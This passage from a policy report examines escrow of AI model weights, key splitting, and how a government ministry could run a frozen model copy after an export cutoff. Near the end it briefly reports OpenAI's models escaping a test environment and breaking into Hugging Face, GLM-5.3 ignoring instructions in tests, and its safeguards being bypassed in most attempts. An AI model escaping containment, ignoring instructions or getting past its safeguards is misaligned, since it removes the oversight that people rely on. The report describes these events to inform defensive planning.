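| Installation manual | Tells strangers what to do, in order | Whenever a rehearsal exposes a mistake |

An escrow deposit can leave out the training data if the customer only wants to run the model. Ryan and Sweet call both the code and the underlying data crucial to an escrow deposit for a language model, and a customer would need the data to retrain the model. But leaving it out removes a huge volume of material that the vendor may have no right to share.

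The same difficulty can affect smaller parts. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* notes that a program often contains other companies' components, such as a spell checker, which the vendor has no right to deposit. An AI vendor might license a safety filter or a chip library on similar terms. The customer should ask for a list of these parts and license them directly where it can.

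Codekeeper copies its customers' material every day, which makes sense for prompts that change constantly. Weights stay fixed between versions, so a deposit within 20 business days of each release would be enough. The agent should keep at least the last two versions in case the newest has an undetected fault.

The main expense of escrow is guarding and testing the copy, since storage costs almost nothing. At roughly two cents per gigabyte a month, a common cloud storage price, a 1.5-terabyte model costs about $30 a month to keep. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so old versions of Claude will remain available to deposit.

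### Testing a file that nobody may read

The agent should hold only an encrypted file. When the file arrives, the agent can compute its hash and compare it with the vendor's, as any recipient would. But the customer also needs to know that the agent still has the file two years later. Asking for the hash again proves little, since the agent could have saved the hash and deleted the file.

The customer can solve this with random checks. Before making the deposit, the vendor divides the encrypted file into blocks, hashes each one, and combines the hashes in pairs repeatedly until one remains. The customer keeps this final hash. Every month it asks the agent for a few hundred random blocks and the intermediate hashes that connect them to the final hash. The agent can answer only if it has those blocks, and the blocks reveal nothing about the model because they are encrypted.

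If the agent had lost 1 per cent of the file, each randomly chosen block would have a 99 per cent chance of being intact. The chance that 300 such blocks would all be intact is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. With 460 blocks, it falls to 1 per cent. Sampling is unlikely to find a single bad block, so the agent should also keep a second copy and check the whole file from time to time.

These checks do not show that the file contains a working model. A vendor could deposit a terabyte of random numbers and still pass every check. Ruling this out requires decrypting the weights and running them, which the vendor can allow only inside a protected processor. The processor loads the deposited file, runs the test prompts, and signs a statement that links the file's hash to the results.

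A small trial has shown that rival parties can share such a machine. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how the non-profit OpenMined put a model from Anthropic and a set of biology questions from Britain's AI Safety Institute into one secure enclave. The institute couldn't read the weights, and Anthropic couldn't read the questions but could see the code that fed them to the model. Once everything was in place, the evaluation took less than two hours. The largest models would need a bigger setup.

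An escrow test should imitate a real release as closely as possible. It should run on the same type of chips the customer uses, without a network connection and with only the manual for guidance. It should also use the key that the customer would receive in an emergency. If the vendor unlocks the file with its own key, the emergency key remains untested.

### Why an order is harder to cover than a bankruptcy

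Court records show whether a vendor has gone bankrupt, so disputes about it are short. Standard escrow release conditions cover bankruptcy, section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code supports the customer, and nobody has forbidden the escrow agent to release the weights.

An order from the home state disrupts almost every part of this process. The vendor is solvent and may not be in breach, because its contract excuses it from doing what the law forbids. It would probably have to object to a release even if it wanted the customer to have the model, and under the usual procedure its objection prevents the agent from releasing the weights. The customer then needs a ruling, possibly from a court in the state that issued the order. Even if the customer wins, the same order may also bind the agent.

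The agreement can remove some of these obstacles. It could base release on the customer's loss of access, for example when the model has been unavailable for 14 days for any reason other than unpaid fees or proven misuse. The vendor would consent to the release when signing the agreement and would not need to act later. An arbitrator outside the home state would have a few days to decide only whether the model had really been unavailable.

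Whether a customer receives the model can depend on the length of the waiting period. Suppose a Fable 5 customer's escrow agreement had required a 14-day outage followed by an objection period of 10 business days. The first period would have ended on 26 June 2026 and the second on about 10 July. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, so the customer would have received nothing. A three-day condition with no objection period would have released the model on 15 June, but the vendor would have wanted its copy back two weeks later.

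A limited form of release would make a short waiting period easier to accept. The agent would unlock the model only on the customer's sealed servers, where the customer could run it but not read it, and the permission would lapse once normal service returned. This is much less risky for the vendor and is enough for a customer that only wants to keep a service running. If the vendor went bankrupt and could no longer fix faults, the customer would receive readable files instead.

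The wording of an escrow agreement can't make an unlawful release lawful, and American prosecutors might treat a clause written to defeat export orders as evidence of intent to evade them. The vendor would be safer showing the whole arrangement to the Commerce Department at the start and asking for permission that covers the deposit and any later release.

#### Permission at the time of deposit

Escrow London's template already requires the vendor to obtain any third-party consents and permissions that the agent needs to provide the service. In a weight escrow, the most important of these would come from the government.

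No published rule now blocks most deposits in friendly countries, but the Trump administration also has a framework for overseeing frontier models. It had not released the framework by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what was still unclear, including whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

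American export rules exempt software and technology that stay encrypted from sender to recipient, subject to conditions on the encryption method and the destination. If the exemption applied to a sealed deposit, the export might not occur until someone abroad received the key. That would make the deposit easier for the vendor, but after a cutoff the customer would need permission to open it from the government that caused the cutoff. A customer should therefore ask in advance for permission that names the file, the key and the release. The Commerce Department could still revoke that permission, but it would have to openly reverse its own earlier decision.

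### Where to put the agent

| Agent's location | When the export takes place | Who could prevent a release | Who could force an early one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home state | At release | The home state, directly | No foreign government |
| Host state | At deposit, unless the encryption exception applies | The home state, if the agent has ties to it | The host government |
| Third country | At deposit, with a re-export at release | That country's government, or the home state through the agent's ties | That country's government, or the host by pressure |

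An American escrow agent works for insolvency but is close to useless against an American order forbidding exports, because releasing the weights would itself be an export. The June directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, as Bracy notes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. An American agent with foreign staff might therefore have had to keep them away from any readable copy, even before any release.

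An agent in the host state gives the customer the most protection, but it is the option the vendor will like least. The host's government could order the agent to open the deposit, perhaps during an unrelated dispute, so to the vendor this is little better than giving the customer the key.

Using an escrow agent in a third country is the natural compromise, but a neutral agent is hard to find even there. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* notes that some American rules apply even to chipmaking equipment that other countries make with American technology. An agent with an American parent, American directors or a large business in New York will probably obey the US government wherever it keeps the weights. An agent that stores deposits on an American company's cloud may be unable to refuse. The third country's government could also decide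 that one customer's model isn't worth a dispute with the United States.

### Splitting the key

The customer can store the encrypted weights in its own building from the first day, while several holders in different countries share the key needed to use them. The customer then doesn't have to wait for anyone to ship a terabyte of data across a border during a crisis.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method for splitting a key among several holders in 1979. Suppose any three of five holders should be able to recover the key. The vendor draws a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the value of the key, and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can find where it crosses the axis. Two holders can't, because infinitely many parabolas pass through two points.

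Take 7 as the key and the curve 7 + 2x + x². The five holders receive its values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. If the first, third and fifth holders meet, they combine their numbers with fixed weightings that depend only on which holders are present:

10 × 15/8 − 22 × 5/4 + 42 × 3/8 = 18.75 − 27.5 + 15.75 = 7

Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so two holders together learn nothing about the key.

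With five shares and three needed, any three holders can release the model. If three refuse, only two remain, so any three can also block it. In general, blocking takes one more refusal than the number of spare shares. The customer therefore has to count how many holders the home state could stop. Imagine that the European health ministry from the earlier contract example chose these five:

| Holder | Address | Tie to the United States | Could Washington stop it? |
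|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | California | American company | Yes |
| An escrow agent | London | American parent company | Yes |
| A commercial bank | Zurich | Branch in New York | Probably |
| The health ministry | Host state | None that matters | No |
| The national archive | Host state | None that matters | No |

The US government could probably stop three of the five, which is enough to block a release, even though only one of them is in America.

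Replacing the bank with a Swiss foundation that does no American business leaves two holders within Washington's reach. The ministry could then get its model, but only if the foundation, the archive and the ministry itself all act. If each has a 95 per cent chance of being reachable and having a working share, the chance that all three do is about 86 per cent. Replacing the London agent as well leaves four holders outside Washington's reach, any three of whom are enough, and raises the chance to nearly 99 per cent.

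The vendor will make the same calculation about the host state. In both versions, the ministry and the archive together hold two shares, so they need only one more holder to open the deposit whenever they like. A fairer division would give one share to the vendor, one to the ministry, and one each to three independent holders in different countries. After an American order, the ministry would need two of those three to cooperate, and Washington would have to win over two to prevent the deposit from being opened. The ministry would also have to win over two to open it without good cause.

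Dividing a secret mathematically doesn't make the holders of its shares independent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) discusses a similar split for a Chinese system that protects the identities behind AI agents, and notes that if the state appoints all the holders, their independence is "institutional, not mathematical". The paper also lists practical difficulties, including replacing and recovering shares across several institutions and the risk that too few holders are available for a legitimate request. An annual rehearsal would reveal lost shares and show whether the vendor had distributed the right ones.

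### Whether a vendor would agree

The most serious objection to escrow is the risk of theft, since an escrow site would give attackers one more target. *AI Security Priorities* warns that an adversary who stole a leading model's weights could wipe out years of technological advantage, and could remove the model's safeguards and distribute it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping weights in very few places, perhaps the data centre that trained the model and a handful of others, and accepts that protecting them against the most capable states could take many years.

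An encrypted deposit whose key is split into five pieces is a much less attractive target than a running server, and the test machine would be exposed for only a few hours a year. The risk is still real, and ordinary escrow firms are not equipped for it. Escode's guide puts the yearly fee for an ordinary deposit at £1,400 to £1,850. A firm charging that little cannot compensate a vendor for losing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. *Source Code Escrow* (Mezrich, 2001) criticised escrow agents' limited liability and weak confidentiality terms even for ordinary programs. Weight escrow would need security closer to that of a central bank's vault, and the customer would have to pay for it.

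Vendors also lack a motive to agree to escrow. Pillion notes in *Contract Corner* that they are reluctant to give source code to third parties even in routine deals. A vendor that keeps the code also keeps the later work of upgrades and repairs, which Out-Law says often earns more than the original licence. Escrow became common because small developers needed to reassure large customers, but the leading AI developers are large, and foreign governments compete for access to their models.

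Regulation may give some customers more influence. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms to plan how they would leave a critical technology supplier, and escrow firms already cite the act when selling their services. If supervisors refused to accept plans that relied on the vendor's goodwill, developers that wanted European banks as customers would have a commercial reason to offer to put their weights in escrow. Codekeeper advises customers to negotiate escrow along with the main contract, because they lose bargaining power once they depend on the product. Governments would have a better chance of getting escrow if they bought together. They could start by asking for escrow of the vendor's previous model, which the vendor has less reason to guard.

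Mezrich doubted that escrow was necessary, because software went out of date quickly, escrowed code was rarely released, and open-source programs were becoming an alternative. Each of these arguments is stronger for AI models, which age faster than most programs and have open-weight competitors. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to keep lawfully obtained open weights and the capacity to run them, because a government might restrict the distribution of open models too. A ministry can download such a model now, without asking a vendor, an agent or four other key holders, and run it while the escrow negotiations continue.

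## Running on the copy after a cutoff

The health ministry in the contract example lost the right to use its model three months after an American order. Suppose it had negotiated better terms, so that its licence survives a cutoff. The ministry owns three identical air-gapped servers with eight AI chips each. Two run the model and the third is a spare. A key device on site lets the ministry restart any of them. The model summarises patients' complaints, drafts letters and answers staff questions about medicines and procurement. Then the United States again forbids the vendor to supply the ministry with software, parts or help.

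### The first day

Just after a cutoff, the model gives the same answers as before, and users can't tell that anything has changed. The vendor's engineers no longer provide support, though it isn't needed yet.

Outside tools fail first. An air-gapped model can't search the web, but it may look things up in files that arrive through the guarded transfer point. If an American company has been sending the ministry a new medicines list every night, the deliveries stop at once, and the model keeps using the last list it received. The ministry's staff can fix this by finding another supplier, perhaps the national medicines regulator. The date of the newest file gives early warning of the problem, and users should see it next to every answer that relies on that file.

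The copy can also be overloaded on the first day. Most of the ministry's staff probably used a cheaper cloud model for everyday work. If the order also covers that model, they will all switch to the copy on the same morning. Users will first notice a longer wait before an answer begins, and the only quick fix is to decide who has to stop using the copy.

### How many people a server can serve

A server's throughput is the number of word fragments, or tokens, that it can write per second. Vendors rarely publish this for closed models, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave figures for one day of its service in early 2025. On average it used about 227 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. Together they read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion, which is about 740 million written tokens per server per day, or 8,600 a second.

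DeepSeek's model had 671 billion parameters and used 37 billion of them for each token. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion for each token, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 would fit on one of the ministry's servers.

A single server would be much slower than DeepSeek's average. DeepSeek spread its model over many servers, so each chip held only a few of the model's experts and could process many requests together. A single server has to hold all of the experts, which leaves less memory for requests. A quarter of DeepSeek's rate, or about 2,000 tokens a second, is a reasonable planning guess, but the vendor should supply a measured figure for the actual model and machine.

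Over an eight-hour working day, that comes to 57.6 million tokens. But people don't spread their requests evenly. If demand in the busiest hour is twice the average, the server can handle only half that total, 28.8 million tokens a day, without long queues.

The number of people this can serve depends on how they use the model. Someone who asks 20 questions a day, at 1,500 tokens per answer including the model's hidden reasoning, uses 30,000 tokens. On longer tasks, GLM-5.2 generated an average of 43,000 tokens each in Artificial Analysis's tests, so someone who gives it ten a day uses 430,000.

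28.8 million ÷ 30,000 = 960 people asking questions

28.8 million ÷ 430,000 = 67 people delegating longer tasks

The ministry's two working servers could therefore support nearly 2,000 people who ask occasional questions, or about 130 who delegate much of their work.

A country with half a million public employees would need about 520 servers for the lighter use alone. If one employee in ten delegated longer tasks, it would need about 1,200. Businesses would need many more. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an American company that hosts models for others, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. Even at DeepSeek's efficiency, counting tokens read as well as written, that volume would take more than 11,000 servers.

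A country could not count on renting the missing capacity after a cutoff. *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026), a newsletter from the AI research group Epoch AI, reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. The ministry therefore has to decide in advance which work will run on the copy. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that the success of national AI plans may depend on separating uses that need a frontier model from those where a "good enough" model will do, and notes that many countries have not done this. The ministry could use a small open-weight model on cheaper machines for routine letters.

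### One month

After a month the model still works, but some certificates may have expired. The ministry can renew the ones it issued for its own network, but not those from the vendor or the chip maker. The key device may reject a server with expired certificates. A server that is already running keeps running, so the fault might stay hidden until the next power cut.

Staff can test safely by restarting the spare server every week while the other two keep working. A failed restart gives them early warning, though a calendar of every expiry date, drawn up before the cutoff, would warn them even sooner.

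The ministry has also missed its first round of security fixes. The importance of such fixes became clearer in October 2026. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the open-weight model GLM-5.3 analyzed fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the flaws they repaired and built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

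Firefox users are exposed to security flaws until the next update reaches them. A ministry that gets no updates stays exposed, and attackers can use every fix published elsewhere to work out where to look. Isolation helps a great deal because an attacker has to get a malicious file through the transfer point or recruit someone inside. The ministry's staff can restrict what passes through that point and patch the open-source programs around the model, but only the vendor can approve changes to the sealed software. The ministry can track its exposure by counting the published flaws in installed programs that it can't patch.

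### Six months

By now a server may well have failed. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 training run, an eight-chip server would be interrupted about once every nine months. Meta traced nearly three-fifths of its interruptions to the chips and their memory. At that rate, two servers have a slightly better than even chance of at least one chip fault in six months. Some faults clear after a restart. A fault that persists usually stops the whole server, because the model is spread over all eight chips.

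The spare takes over and users notice little, but the next failure will halve the ministry's capacity. Its technicians can replace fans, drives and power supplies from ordinary stock. To replace an AI chip, they need a seller who is willing and permitted to supply one, and the sealed server has to accept it. They can often see a failure coming in the chips' logs, which count corrected memory errors. A rising count is a reason to move work off a server before it stops.

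A buyer should also settle who may open the machine's case. Google Cloud describes the machine for connected Gemini as "Google-managed hardware" on one page, but says in its product overview that the customer is responsible for maintenance.

The safety filters also become outdated, because people keep finding new ways to phrase forbidden requests and the vendor no longer updates the filters to catch them. On an isolated network, the likely offender is an employee, perhaps one trying to extract patients' records. Staff can limit each user's access to data and add their own filter in front of the model. They can also try a growing collection of published tricks every month and record how many succeed, to see how fast the old filters are weakening.

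The model's knowledge is also out of date, though this is easier to fix. If the government has changed its procurement rules since the model was trained, staff can include the new text with each question. If users start having to correct more answers, staff have probably missed a change.

### Two years

If the ministry has maintained the site well, the copy may still be running. Its two working servers would have had about three chip faults, so one spare was probably too few. Staff might build one good server from two broken ones, unless the seal treats this as tampering. Some of the people who installed the system have left. The ministry has replaced its records software, and the new version may send requests in a form the old model's software can't read, but a programmer can write a small converter. A good measure of the site's condition is how long staff take to restart everything and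 whether that time is growing.

The greater loss is that the copy falls behind newer models. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, scores 129 on that index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 two years later. A customer who had frozen GPT-4o could have replaced it with a better model for free after nine months, when OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141 and can run on a single AI chip.

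### What a frozen copy is worth

The performance advantage of a closed copy is only its lead over the best free open-weight model. Three numbers determine that lead:

- **L** is how many months open-weight models trail the best closed models.
- **d** is how many months the on-premises version trails the best closed models on the day it is installed.
- **r** is the number of months between one installed version and the next.

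A cutoff at a random moment finds the copy halfway between two deliveries on average. The copy is then d + r/2 months behind the frontier, and the open-weight model is L months behind. The difference is the copy's lead:

lead = L − d − r/2

With the illustrative values L = 5, d = 2 and r = 3, the average lead is 5 − 2 − 1.5 = 1.5 months. The lead is three months just after a delivery and zero just before the next. After the cutoff, the copy stops improving. If open-weight models keep improving at the same pace, the lead shrinks by one month every month, so an open-weight model would catch up after about six weeks on average.

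#### Estimates for 2026

Epoch AI found that L has averaged four months since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives the same figure from a Mozilla report. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates a wider gap. It judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. It put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

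The choice of tests explains some of this. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen. A ministry's own work is more like a private test, so six months is a fair central value for L, and eight is quite possible.

It is also unclear whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of three months, so the gap has widened slightly on that measure. On tests of cyber skills, it has narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute.

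No vendor publishes d, but two release dates give a rough idea of it. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, between one and four months before Los Alamos had it running. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 14 months before Microsoft reported installing it on its top-secret cloud. That installation was a first attempt, and a vendor should be much faster now.

The frontier is also often ahead of the vendor's own newest model. In early September 2026, Google's newest Flash model scored 157 on Epoch's index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), about the same score OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had reached in March. A customer that installed the Flash model the day it was released would have started with d at about six.

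The public release schedule sets a lower limit on r. Between August 2025 and April 2026, a new main GPT model came out about every two months and a new Claude Opus about every three, according to release dates collected by Epoch AI. A customer who has to carry in and test each version will usually update less often. The invented ministry's contract provided for a delivery every six months.

| Case | L | d | r | Average lead | Lead just before a delivery |
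|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 months | 0 |
| Central estimate for 2026 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 | −3 months |
| Wide gap, fast vendor | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5.5 months | 4 months |
| Narrow gap, slower vendor | 4 | 4 | 6 | −3 months | −6 months |
| Lighter model, yearly updates | 6 | 6 | 12 | −6 months | −12 months |

A minus sign means the open-weight model is ahead. On the central estimate, the ministry's copy is on average no better than an open-weight model on the day of the cutoff, and six months later it is half a year behind.

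Of the three numbers, d matters most. Each extra month of d removes a full month of lead, while an extra month of r removes half a month on average, and known values of d also vary most. Starting from the central estimate, changing L from four to eight months moves the average lead from −2 to +2 months, changing r from three to twelve moves it from +1.5 to −3, and changing d from one to fourteen moves it from +2 to −11. If GPT-4 is left out and d goes only up to six, the range for d is +2 to −3, slightly wider than the other two. Buyers can negotiate d and r but not L, so a contract that sets a maximum age for each delivered version is worth more than one that promises frequent deliveries of old versions.

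The formula slightly understates the copy's lead, because the ministry also needs time to download, check and test an open-weight model. If that takes a month, the lead is a month longer in every row.

### Where the gap is wider

An average measured in months can hide a task that one model often completes and another never does. AISI and CAISI found such a task when they tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, a week after its release.

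*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model had to turn each flaw into a working attack. It scored 32 per cent overall for completing some of the early steps, such as making the program crash, but it never achieved full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. The best closed models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

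In a second test, the models attacked a simulated company network that had no active defenders and would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it six and seven times.

This lead seems a strong reason to hold a closed copy, at least for a security agency, but only if the vendor delivers a version meant for defensive security, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 for its selected partners. The testers had disabled the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and a copy installed with its filters on would probably refuse much of this work.

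A customer that had frozen the best closed model in April would also have had a clear advantage over free models for only perhaps four months. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a free model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had in April. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but independent results also suggest that the lead was short. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch's cyber index put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, though some scores on that index come from only a few tests.

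*EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* argues that even a few months can be decisive in fields with an adversary, such as cyber security, intelligence and financial markets. An attacker needs to find only one hole in the large system a defender has to protect. This is a good reason to want continuous access to the newest model, but a much weaker reason to want a frozen copy, because the attackers' tools keep improving after the defender's tools have stopped.

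### The value of a familiar model

The best argument for the frozen copy is that it can be useful in a crisis even if the newest free model is better. The ministry's staff already know which questions it gets wrong. They have adjusted their prompts to it, connected it to their records and obtained security approval. If they changed models in the week of a cutoff, they would have to redo all of this when they had the least time.

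Some evidence supports this view. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it ran fast on their own machines and was simple to use. The essay on EU sovereignty warns that getting a weaker model to perform well can take so much expert time that the savings disappear. Epoch's test of six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work supports this warning. The open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart.

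New models can also behave unpredictably. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests by the security company Irregular. A hospital should check its replacement model for this behavior before an emergency.

The closed copy may also have better safeguards, even if its filters are out of date. Fasano's team used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

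All of this favours a tested model over an untested one. If the ministry tests an open-weight model before the cutoff, that model will be familiar too. The closed copy is then useful for the first weeks or months, while staff move work to the open-weight model at a sensible pace.

### Keeping an open-weight model ready

The fallback costs little to store. It mainly needs an unsealed fourth server, because the other three may run only what the vendor has approved. GLM-5.2 would fit on this server, but Kimi K3 would need two servers.

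The ministry can update this model whenever it likes, and nobody can withdraw it. For this reason, AISI calls open-weight models a dependable base. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

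The ministry would have to provide the safeguards itself, including filters, access limits and records of use. It would also want to check the model for political bias and hidden faults. This concern with Chinese models resembles the Pentagon's worry about Claude. Tests can miss hidden faults, so the ministry should not let the model act without human approval.

The owner of an open-weight model can also improve it, which the holder of a sealed copy can't. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters retrained Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba, for legal, tax and news work. The retraining took three months, with no more than three dozen technical staff and 368 Nvidia B200 chips. The model's average score on tests the company selected rose from 73.0 to 78.5, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 79.5. Its coding score fell from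 43.9 to 39.9.

The final training run cost under $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million, mostly for research and engineering that the company can reuse. One ministry could not afford that, but a national government, or several small ones together, easily could. A project like this also takes far more chips than the ministry's three servers contain, so a government that wants this option has to secure the chips before a cutoff.

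### A drill

The ministry can test most of these preparations in a drill lasting one working day. The drill should involve the people who would be on duty in a real cutoff, not the specialists who installed the system.

1. **Cut the link.** Staff close the transfer point, including the nightly medicines list, and agree not to contact the vendor. They write down everything they would have asked it.
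2. **Restart everything.** They switch off all the servers and the key device, wait an hour, and start again from cold using the printed manual. They record how long it takes until the model answers its first question.
3. **Lose a server.** Someone unplugs one of the two working servers without warning, and the others bring the spare into service.
4. **Run real work.** The usual number of people use the model at the same time, on that day's complaints and letters. They also repeat several hundred finished cases from the previous month, and experienced staff compare the answers with what the ministry actually sent.
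5. **Switch to the fallback.** Some users do the same cases on the open-weight model. The staff who judge the answers don't know which model wrote them.
6. **Restore and repair.** The ministry reopens the transfer point and assigns each problem to a named person with a deadline.

The holder of the copy should set pass marks before testing it, such as a restart within four hours, a wait of no more than ten seconds at the busiest time, and usable answers in 95 per cent of cases. With 300 test cases, a result of 95 per cent has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, which is precise enough to detect a serious problem but not to separate two similar models.

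Step 5 gives the ministry its own estimate of the gap. If the judges can't tell the two models apart on the ministry's real work, the closed copy has no meaningful lead there, whatever the public tests show, and the ministry can reconsider what it pays for the copy at the next renewal. If the closed copy is clearly better at one kind of work, the ministry can reserve it for that work when capacity runs short.

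A drill twice a year is probably enough, plus another after each new version. The first drill should start with the spare server alone. If the server fails to restart because it lacks a certificate or signature, the vendor can still supply one.
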